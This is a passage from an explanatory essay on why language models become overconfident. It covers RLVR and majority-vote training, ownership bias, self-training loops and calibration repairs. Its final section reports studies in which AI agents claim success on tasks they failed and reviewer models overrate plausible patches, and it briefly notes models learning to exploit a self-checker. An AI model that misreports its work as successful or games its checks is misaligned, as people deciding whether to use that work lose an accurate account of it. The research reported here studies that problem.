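This explains why a model guesses, but not why it is too sure of its guesses. If training rewards only the answer, the model could answer every question and truthfully add "I'm 25% sure" without losing any reward. Exaggerating its confidence wouldn't change the reward either, so some further process has to push confidence up.

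### When probability piles up

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured confidence during RLVR by training Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on maths problems using GRPO. They tested it on AIME24, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems, with eight attempts at each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became highly confident in nearly all its answers.

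ECE can fall simply because a model gets more answers right, so they also used *positive calibration error*, which counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362, less than confidence did, presumably because accuracy improved too. Most of the overconfidence was there before RLVR began. The rise in overconfidence is less clear than the rise in confidence, and it comes from one fairly small model and a test with only 30 problems.

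Ma and colleagues offer a proof that such training leads to extreme confidence. A *path* is a complete response, including the reasoning. For a given question, the expected reward is the total probability of all the correct paths:

$$J = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} p(y)$$

They claim that every way of maximizing J puts all the probability on a single correct path, unless training explicitly encourages variety. In a short proof, they note that J is a linear function of the probabilities, and that such a function reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one path has a probability of 1.

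But this shows only that at least one of the best solutions is at a corner. Suppose a question has three correct paths. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is always right, so it gets the same reward as a model that always takes the same correct path.

The way models learn could still favour one path. In the simplest version of reward training, each path has its own adjustable score, and the model's probability of taking each path depends on these scores. A path the model takes more often has more effect on the average update, so the score of a common correct path rises faster than that of a rare one. The table shows training on a question where the model initially takes one correct path 40% of the time, another correct path 10% of the time, and a wrong path 50% of the time.

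| Accuracy so far | Common correct path | Rare correct path | Wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 74% | 64% | 11% | 26% |
| 93% | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| 99% | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The common path begins four times as likely as the rare one and ends about 30 times as likely, though both earn the full reward. If the two started equal, one could still become more likely by chance, because it turned up more often in the model's attempts. The penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts this widening gap. At the optimum of the reward and penalty combined, both correct paths gain by the same factor, so the ratio stays at four to one. Real networks are more complicated, because the same adjustable numbers affect many paths at once.

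If every path a model might take leads to the right answer, it should be 100% sure of that answer, so concentrating on one correct path isn't overconfidence. The measurements also may not show this kind of concentration. Ma and colleagues define one measure of confidence as the probability of the whole response, but a 500-token solution would need an average probability of about 0.9997 per token to reach 0.88. That is implausibly high for hard competition problems, so the reported figures probably reflect some other measure, such as a percentage the model stated or an average probability per token.

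A better explanation starts with questions that the model can't answer with certainty. Suppose many questions look alike to it, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%. If the model answers A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p).

| Probability the model gives to A | Average loss in pretraining (lower is better) | Average reward in RLVR (higher is better) |
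|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.70 |

If A is right 70% of the time, the model does best in pretraining by giving A a probability of 70%, but in RLVR it does best by always answering A. The corner argument applies because A is strictly better than B, so only one corner gives the highest reward. At that corner the model gives A a probability of 100%, which makes it overconfident by 30 percentage points even though every verdict it received was correct.

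The model's accuracy has also risen from 58% to 70%, because it has stopped giving the answer it considered less likely. It has learned nothing new about the questions. So some of the accuracy that RLVR adds can come from the same change that ruins the output probabilities as a measure of confidence. This doesn't apply directly to percentages that a model states in words, since a model that always answers A could still say that it is 70% sure.

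### Sharp answers to unfamiliar questions

Training can make a model much more accurate on the questions it practises, which may justify its higher confidence on them. But the gain in confidence may carry over to new questions more than the gain in accuracy does.

Ma and colleagues explain this overconfidence by continuity. A network's outputs change smoothly as its input changes, so if it is nearly certain about a practice question, it will also be nearly certain about sufficiently similar ones. But changing one digit in a maths problem can change the right answer, so the network can be nearly certain of a memorized answer that is now wrong. Suppose training widens the gap between the scores of the top two answers from 1 to 6, which raises the probability of the top answer from 73% to 99.8%. If each gap is half as large on a slightly different problem, the model gives its top answer a probability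 of 95% after training, compared with 62% before.

The continuity argument shows that a region of excessive confidence surrounds each practice question, but that region may be too small to include the questions people ask. Sharpness can spread further if training changes something that affects all answers. Suppose it triples the gaps between scores everywhere, which has the same effect as lowering the model's temperature. A 60% answer then gets 77%, and an 80% answer gets over 98%. The answers stay in the same order, so the top answer is right as often as before. Training can therefore make a model sharper on every subject at once, even though the model has to learn the facts of each subject separately.

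### Six models before and after

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with their base versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. *Instruction tuning*, the paper's term for the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but raised ECE by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat, with marked user and assistant turns, added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE.

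The researchers calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities of all four options, not just the one the model chose. Only one option is right, and the four probabilities should add up to about 100%, so a model can't be too confident in all the options at once. A high ECE here mostly means that the model's probabilities are too extreme, as the concentration argument predicts.

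The comparison can't show how much of the rise in expected calibration error (ECE) comes from rewards, because post-training also includes training on example answers, and the researchers compared models only before and after the whole process. ECE rose in all six models, but by only 2 points for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) and by 32 points for Gemma 3 with 4 billion. Without that Gemma model, the average rise would have been about 9 points.

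Instruction-tuned models were still worse calibrated than base models, on average, when the researchers asked them directly about their confidence. This was true of all three measures: the probability of "true" when asked whether an answer was correct, a percentage, and a choice of words from "very low" to "very high".

### An answer labelled as the model's own

The same study tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers placed an answer in either the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how many percentage points more confident the model was when the answer appeared to be its own.

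| Model and size in billions of parameters | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call a model's greater confidence in its own answer than in the user's *ownership bias*. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in the user's answer. The main exception is the larger Llama model, which had hardly any bias when it stated its confidence as a percentage or in words. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the larger Qwen model had more bias than the smaller one with both methods.

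The researchers suggest that a model assigns more confidence to an answer in its own turn because it would normally have written something else if it had judged that answer wrong. This would often be reasonable for an answer the model had actually chosen, since the six models chose the right option about 73% of the time on average in the chat format. But in this test, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, and three of the four were wrong. Some of the extra confidence may therefore be a sensible inference from a misleading transcript. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the answer's position may not explain the whole gap.

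Further tests used a single answer to each question instead of four options, so the first objection applies less to them. The average gap was 7.5 to 19.6 points on MMLU questions without listed options, and 10.1 to 19.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On GSM8K, however, the larger Qwen model's gap was about one point when it stated its confidence, and the larger Gemma model's gap was 3.1 points or less with every method.

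Most of this evidence comes from open models that are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers also ran the MMLU test on one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and found gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The bias therefore isn't limited to small open models, but a single result can't show how common it is among commercial ones. All the test questions had definite answers, so the results don't show whether models also overrate their own essays or advice.

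An easy remedy suggested by ownership bias is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this reduced average ECE from 0.29 to 0.19 when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", from 0.61 to 0.43 when the model stated a percentage, and from 0.50 to 0.24 when it used words. The instruction-tuned models ended up better calibrated than their base versions only when confidence was expressed in words, where the base versions had an average ECE of 0.34.

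The MMLU test probably makes the remedy look more effective than it is. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence across the board would have reduced ECE, even if it didn't help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. The remedy could make a model that is usually right underconfident. The tests with one answer per question are more encouraging, since average ECE was also lower there when the answer appeared to come from the user, by 6 to 18 points depending on the task and method. The remedy requires a small change to the prompt and no retraining, so developers can easily check whether it helps with the questions their users ask.

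## What happens when a model learns from its own verdicts?

Developers sometimes let a language model supply its own feedback, because checking answers is expensive and some questions have no answer key. The model answers a question several times, or measures how sure it is, and developers use the result in training as a verdict on the model's work. Each round of training starts from the model that the last round produced, so an error in the model's confidence can affect the next verdict too.

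### Rewarding the favourite answer

In *majority-vote* training, the model answers each question many times. Responses that give the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. It always gives one option a probability of 60%, and this more likely option is right on 70 of the questions. A single sampled answer is then right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. If the model samples often enough for the more likely option to win every vote, training pushes that option's probability toward 100%.

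| Confidence in the favourite (also the share of samples rewarded) | Accuracy of a sampled answer | False praise rate | Confidence minus the favourite's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 0.39 | −10 points |
| 70% | 58% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.79 | +20 points |
| 100% | 70% | 1.00 | +30 points |

As in the RLVR example, accuracy rises only because the model stops giving its second choice. It starts out underconfident about its favourites, is perfectly calibrated for a moment at 70%, and ends up 30 points overconfident. When Karim's clients praised his faulty manuals, the false praise rate stayed the same however many he delivered. Here it climbs to 1, because the only wrong answers the model still gives are the ones it votes for. (The outside checks used in RLVR would never reward the wrong favourites on the other 30 questions.)

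Votes with fewer samples are less predictable. With eight samples and ties broken at random, the model's second choice wins about 29% of the time, so training sometimes pushes the model away from its most likely answer. With 64 samples, the second choice wins about 5% of the time.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state this result as a formal proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* and call it model collapse. If the most frequent of the sampled answers earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, training to maximize the reward drives the probability of the model's most probable answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

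He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how the probability grows. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training reached its optimum in every round, each round would multiply the odds of the majority answer by the same factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

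With β at 1, the model's 60% becomes 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training takes one small step per round, so the percentage rises more slowly. He et al. assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. A probability can keep rising and still level off below 1, so for it to approach 1, the steps must also not shrink too fast.

The growth compounds because the penalty in this formula is measured from the latest model. If developers measured it from the original model instead, the odds would be multiplied only once, and confidence would stop at 80%. But a light penalty does little to limit confidence in either case, since with β at 0.05, a single multiplication raises the odds by a factor of almost 500 million.

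### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems. For a while, majority-vote rewards worked at least as well as rewards for correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then the model's accuracy fell while its repeated answers to the same problem kept agreeing more. Agreement between repeated answers is one way to measure confidence, so the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy widened.

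Accuracy can also fall, rather than stay at 70% as in the 100-question example. The example treats each question separately, but a network uses the same adjustable numbers for all of them, and training can produce a single answer that wins every vote. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem and always earns the full reward because its answers always agree.

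He and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's certainty, which failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. At 95% per token, a 10-token response has a probability of 60% and a 50-token response has 8%. Two other rewards were based on *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens and is zero when the model is certain. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Models degraded most slowly with majority voting and with a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform. Tuning the training settings changed when a model collapsed but rarely prevented it. With the most stable combination of settings they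 found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

Training on one problem at a time showed why the early gains have a limit. When He and colleagues did this for 25 problems, rewarding low entropy, the model kept its initial preferred answer on 22 of them and became surer of it. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

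The number of problems mattered more than the researchers expected. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems didn't collapse, but models trained on 512 or more did. Even when the researchers picked 32 problems on which almost all the model's majority answers were wrong, its accuracy on two separate competition tests still improved. They suggest that a model trained on a small set memorizes a few answers without changing how it works in general.

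A model can avoid collapse and still become overconfident. On those 32 problems, the model moved toward full agreement on answers that were almost all wrong, which a developer who looked only at the competition scores would miss.

### When more confidence means better answers

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reported much better results from a similar reward. Their method, RENT, rewards a response for having low average entropy and uses no answer key. They tried it on six models and five sets of maths and science questions. The table compares RENT with other rewards on one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

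| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Reward for correct format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random rewards | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Confidence (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

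RENT raised average accuracy by 7.5 points. Random rewards and rewards only for putting the answer in the expected format each raised it by 2.6 points, so about a third of RENT's gain didn't require any information about confidence. The other 4.9 points are hard to explain away. RENT's lead over majority voting is less certain because it comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems.

On every benchmark except GSM8K, which has separate training questions, the models practised on the same questions they were later tested on, though without seeing the answers. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward for only three of the six models. Most of the evidence therefore concerns improvement on a fixed set of questions.

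This fits with what He and colleagues found. If the answer a model is most likely to give is right more often than a random sample of its answers, making the model more likely to give it raises accuracy, as it did from 54% to 70% in the example. Small sets of questions also make collapse less likely, and four of the five sets that Prabhudesai and colleagues used had 500 questions or fewer. He and colleagues found collapse when they used far more problems and kept training. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, their seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse.

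A model can get better at reasoning without becoming better calibrated. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together during training, and concluded that their models were well calibrated overall, though overconfident on some answers. But a correlation between confidence and accuracy doesn't show how large the gap between them is. In the 100-question example, confidence rises from 60% to 100% while accuracy rises from 54% to 70%, so the gap grows from 6 to 30 percentage points. Prabhudesai and colleagues do warn that overconfidence could make their method fail catastrophically.

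### Revising the same answer

A model can also act on its own verdicts without being trained on them. In *self-revision*, it answers a question, writes feedback on the answer and revises it, and may repeat this several times. Its earlier answer stays in its context, labelled as its own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found ownership bias under this condition.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested self-revision on MMLU with two open models, Llama-2-7b-chat and a reasoning model based on Llama. They used simple prompts, prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and versions of the models they had fine-tuned to correct themselves. They report that expected calibration error generally rose over successive rounds. The models' high-confidence answers were also less accurate by the fifth round than in the first.

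Part of that rise may come from worse answers. With simple prompts, Llama's accuracy tended to fall as it revised, which would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stayed the same. The longest conversations also reached Llama's limit of 4,096 tokens, and the researchers attribute a late drop in accuracy to this. These are fairly old, small models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

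Huang and colleagues also tested when to recalibrate a model that revises its answers. They adjusted its temperature once before the revisions, once after them, or after every round. The paper is inconsistent about which worked best. According to the abstract, recalibrating after every round reduced ECE most. According to the introduction, discussion of results and conclusion, recalibrating once after the revisions worked best, and the discussion adds that ECE stayed relatively high with recalibration every round. The paper gives these results only in charts, with no table to settle the question.

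Recalibrating at the end is probably the better choice. Huang and colleagues suggest that revision shifts the model's confidence, which would undo an earlier correction. But that doesn't explain why correcting it after every round, including the last, should do worse than correcting it once, so I would treat the advantage of a single correction as unproven.

### Why self-training need not sharpen a model

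Some models train on their own answers without judging them. This amounts to accepting every answer as right, so the false praise rate is 1. In principle, such a model's confidence can stay the same, as Karim's can when his clients praise everything.

Suppose the model again gives its top answer a probability of 60%. If it labels each question with its top answer and trains on those labels, the target probability is 100%, so every step raises its confidence. Machine-learning researchers call such labels *pseudo-labels*. A wrong pseudo-label makes the model more confident in its mistake, and the next set of labels repeats the mistake. This is known as *confirmation bias*, and *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) cites 2020 work by Eric Arazo and colleagues that linked it to overconfidence.

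Now suppose the model draws each label at random from its own probabilities. The favourite comes up 60% of the time and pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − 0.6. The other option comes up 40% of the time and pushes the favourite's score down in proportion to 0.6. On average, the push is

$$0.6\times(1-0.6) - 0.4\times 0.6 = 0$$

Sumit and colleagues give the general argument. Let p(y) be the model's probability for answer y, and let ∇ stand for the direction in which training would adjust the model's numbers to increase a quantity. The average adjustment is

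$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \ln p(y) = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the model's numbers are.

This holds only on average and only for the model as it is when it draws the samples. If the model memorizes one random label for each of the 100 questions, it will learn the option it originally considered more likely for about 60 of them and the other option for about 40. Its average probability for the originally likelier option is still 60%, but it is now almost certain of every answer. It is right 54% of the time, so it is overconfident by 46 points, even more than after majority voting.

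### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues tested how far a real loop departs from this ideal. In each round, Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions and then trained on its own answers twice. After five rounds, they tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions it hadn't trained on. They ran the loop three times with different random seeds, which change the answers the model samples and the course of its training.

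The starting model was right 57.3% of the time but had a mean confidence of 96.3%. It was so overconfident that ordinary measures could barely detect a change. The researchers therefore used half of the test questions to find a temperature that calibrated the starting model, applied the same temperature after five rounds, and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

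| | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| Entropy on its own training answers (start and after four rounds) | 0.293 | 0.117 |

Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, but confidence ended up 4.9 points above accuracy at the calibrated temperature. That gap is small compared with the model's 39-point gap before calibration. The three runs gave similar figures, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

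Users are least likely to check the model's most confident answers, so the drop in those answers' accuracy may matter more to them. Of the 120 answers in the most confident fifth, about 104 were right at the start and 96 at the end. AUROC doesn't show this drop clearly because it gives every pair of right and wrong answers equal weight. Changing the temperature can lower the model's confidence overall, but it can't be relied on to move the extra mistakes down the confidence ranking.

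### Fitting twice and leaving out the unlikely

The loop departed from the zero-gradient argument in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, and by the second pass the answer was no longer a fresh sample from the model being trained. It also used *top-p sampling*, a common setting that limited the model's choice at each step to the most probable tokens that together made up at least 95% of the probability. If one token had 96%, the model always chose it, and the tokens that made up the other 4% were left out of the training data at that step.

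The effect of top-p sampling compounds over rounds, because the sharper the model becomes, the less of its remaining uncertainty gets into the next round's answers. At the start, a single token had at least 95% of the probability at 73% of the steps, and after five rounds it did at 90% of them.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. The table shows the average share of its entropy that the model kept from one round to the next, and how far its confidence ended up above or below its accuracy.

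| Training loop | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: each answer twice, top-p sampling | 3 | 80% | +4.9 |
| Each answer twice, exact sampling | 1 | 86% | +2.6 |
| Random half of the answers, each twice | 3 | 88% | −0.3 |
| Each answer once, top-p sampling | 3 | 94% | −1.7 |
| Each answer once, exact sampling | 1 | 100% | −7.3 |

Without repetition or top-p sampling, entropy stayed flat for the four rounds measured, as the argument predicts. Sumit and colleagues conclude that repetition caused most of the sharpening and top-p sampling caused the rest.

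How much of the effect is due to repetition is less certain. Training once on every answer takes half as many steps as the standard loop, and so does training twice on half of the answers. The model trained the second way still saw repeated answers, yet it kept 88% of its entropy per round and showed no overconfidence. So more than half of the benefit of a single pass could come from training for fewer steps. Single passes did preserve more entropy for the same number of steps, which suggests that repetition has some effect of its own.

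The last row also shows that the model became underconfident on the multiple-choice test even though its entropy on its training answers didn't change. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already expects makes it surer, while giving more weight to tokens it doubts makes it less sure. The −7.3 could also be partly chance, since it comes from a single seed. The result supports the explanation of why entropy falls, but it doesn't show how to calibrate a model.

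Other changes also had mixed effects. Adding a reward for entropy left the model calibrated, and ignoring tokens to which it already assigned more than 90% probability left it nearly calibrated. Neither clearly improved AUROC. *Focal loss*, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, raised AUROC to 0.742 but left the model 13.2 points underconfident. Training on two exact samples per question instead of one raised AUROC by the same amount and left the model 6.9 points underconfident.

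### Resetting the temperature without an answer key

If self-training mainly changes a model's temperature, resetting the temperature should repair most of the damage. Choosing the right temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Sumit and colleagues avoided the need for answers by using *entropy matching*, a simplified version of an earlier method. After each round, they chose the temperature that made the model's average entropy on the test questions equal to that of the calibrated starting model.

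Suppose the starting model gave two options probabilities of 70% and 30%, and these were well calibrated. Its entropy was 0.61. After training, it gives them 85% and 15%, and its entropy is 0.42. Raising the temperature to about 2.05 restores the original entropy and probabilities. This method needs no answer key after the first calibration, but it assumes that the model's accuracy hasn't changed. If training had raised its accuracy to 85%, the same adjustment would make it 15 points underconfident.

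| Expected calibration error after five rounds | Starting temperature | Entropy matching | Temperature refitted with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| Half of the answers replaced with correct ones | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |

Entropy matching came within 0.010 of refitting with known answers in every version of the loop except a single-seed test of label smoothing. But it did not improve the standard loop's ECE, because the starting temperature was still about as good as any other. Its large gains came from correcting *under*confidence. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model. Entropy matching cut ECE from 0.247 to 0.057 after training on correct answers only, but after standard self-training it cut ECE only from 0.086 to 0.080 with one seed and from 0.088 to 0.073 with another. So entropy matching tracks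 changes in temperature well, but it has hardly been tested on severe overconfidence from self-training.

Pairing it with focal loss worked best. The model still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the standard loop did after the same adjustment (AUROC of 0.750 against 0.699), and its calibration error fell to about the standard loop's level.

### What makes the gap grow

A model has a systematic reason to become surer of its answers when it accepts only the confident ones, but not when it accepts all of them equally. When Sumit and colleagues kept the half of each round's answers that the model was most confident in, the model ended up 4.6 points overconfident, compared with −0.3 points when they kept a random half. This was a single run with one selection rule, and the researchers call it a warning, not a result. Stronger evidence from majority voting points in the same direction.

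If accuracy holds steady, the gap can grow only until confidence reaches 100%, so the model in the 100-question example can be at most 30 points too sure of its favourites. The danger in a long loop is that accuracy starts to fall while confidence stays at 100%.

New information can prevent that, even when the model does the checking itself. He and colleagues trained models to solve Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, and had them check their own solutions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The models' verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the models learned to exploit the checker, but then recovered. The share of correct solutions rose throughout. The method depended on how well a model followed instructions to check. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts,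 while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

A few verified examples may also help. In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of checked solutions into training that otherwise rewarded self-certainty. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 54.1% accuracy on four tests, compared with 49.4% with a method based on self-certainty alone.

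Overconfidence is therefore most likely to grow in a loop that rewards the answers the model already rates most likely, trains repeatedly on the same few samples, leaves out unlikely alternatives and never adds outside information. Sampling exactly from the model's distribution and training on each sample once removes the systematic push toward certainty. Developers still need to keep some questions with known answers out of training, because neither the model's agreement with itself nor its entropy measures how often it is right.

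## How well do AI agents judge whether their work succeeded?

AI agents often report success on work that has failed. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Checking a finished job can take a person hours, so someone deciding whether to use the work may have only the agent's own report to rely on.

In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot and announced when they had finished. The researchers compared these announcements with the state of the simulated world. Every model that made mistakes sometimes claimed success after failing, and DeepSeek V3.1 believed it had succeeded in every trial. (Claude never failed, so the trials couldn't show whether it would have noticed a failure.)

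### One hundred software tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested longer and harder work in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A typical solution changes about 107 lines of code in four files, and an attempt could take 15 minutes. Automatic tests showed whether the agent's proposed set of changes, called a *patch*, solved the problem.

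A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished patch. It could read the code but not run it. The experiment therefore measures how well a model judges the work of a copy of itself, and developers often use models as reviewers in this way.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
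| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With 100 tasks, chance could move a success rate of 35% by about 9 points either way, far too little to explain gaps of 34 to 55 points. The estimates also barely separated good patches from bad. For estimates made after reading the patches, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Both intervals include 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

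Always predicting a model's average success rate would have been more accurate than using the model's own estimates for individual patches. For GPT, a constant prediction of 35% would have earned a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), while GPT's own estimates scored 0.40. The same comparison gives 0.20 against 0.36 for Claude and 0.17 against 0.65 for Gemini.

### Why seeing the patch didn't help

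Reading the patch did not detectably help the three models predict success, even though they had more information than when they read only the task. All three did slightly worse with the patch, but the differences are well within chance, since GPT's interval before the work was 0.50 to 0.75 and Claude's was 0.49 to 0.78.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer has to think about what could go wrong when estimating before the work, while a finished patch draws attention to how reasonable it looks. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the reviewer gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without looking it up. After reading a patch whose logic seemed sound, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed.

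A patch that looks right is weak evidence of success if failed patches often look right too. Suppose 95% of working patches look right to a reviewer, and so do 85% of failed ones. Looking right should then multiply the odds of success by only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. If the model succeeds 35% of the time, the estimated chance that this patch works should rise to 38%. Language models are good at writing code that looks right, and a reviewer who can't run the code may have little besides its appearance to judge it by.

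### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to search for bugs before giving an estimate. One patch that failed had added a book identifier to the fields a library website fetched from its database. The ordinary reviewer thought the change was small and sensible, and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the website's response.

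Looking for bugs lowered average estimates by 13 to 15 points. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches that reviewers rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. The search raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

But most of the patches failed, so lowering confidence equally on all of them would also have improved calibration. To see whether the search did more than that, the researchers compared how much confidence fell on working patches and on failed ones.

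| Average fall in the estimate (points) | Working patches | Failed patches | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.09 |

GPT simply became less confident about everything. *Platt scaling*, a standard repair that fits a curve relating stated confidence to known results, worked much better for it and cut the calibration error to 0.01. But this doesn't make GPT a good reviewer, because its estimates barely separated good patches from bad. A calibrated version has to give almost every patch about a 35% chance, much as Tom gave every passage 70%.

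For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed patches than on working ones, which suggests that the search found real faults. The evidence is weak because neither difference is statistically significant, and Gemini had only 22 working patches.

Agreement among the three models was also a poor sign that their judgments were correct. Before the work, they agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

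### Judging another model's patch

Ownership bias, a model's extra confidence in its own answers, does not seem to explain these results. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on a smaller set of 25. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%.

GPT's preference may have been partly justified, because its patches worked more often than Gemini's in the full set of tasks. But both models were also overconfident about each other's work. A general tendency to trust plausible code explains this better than a preference for one's own code does, so using a rival company's model as the reviewer won't necessarily fix the overconfidence.

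### Confidence along the way

If an agent's confidence fell when it was heading for failure, a developer could save money by stopping it early. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each attempt. GPT's average estimate fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67% and Claude's from 58% to 17%.

Confidence fell almost as much on tasks the agents went on to solve as on tasks they failed. Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points against 38). Its average confidence of 17% was below its true success rate, yet reviewers built on the same model rated the finished patches 61% likely to succeed. The instructions probably explain part of this gap, because the researchers told the models to consider signs of confusion during the work but not in the ordinary final review.

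Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite pattern in some models. They tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. The agents could use a tool up to 70 times per task and estimated their chance of success after each use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

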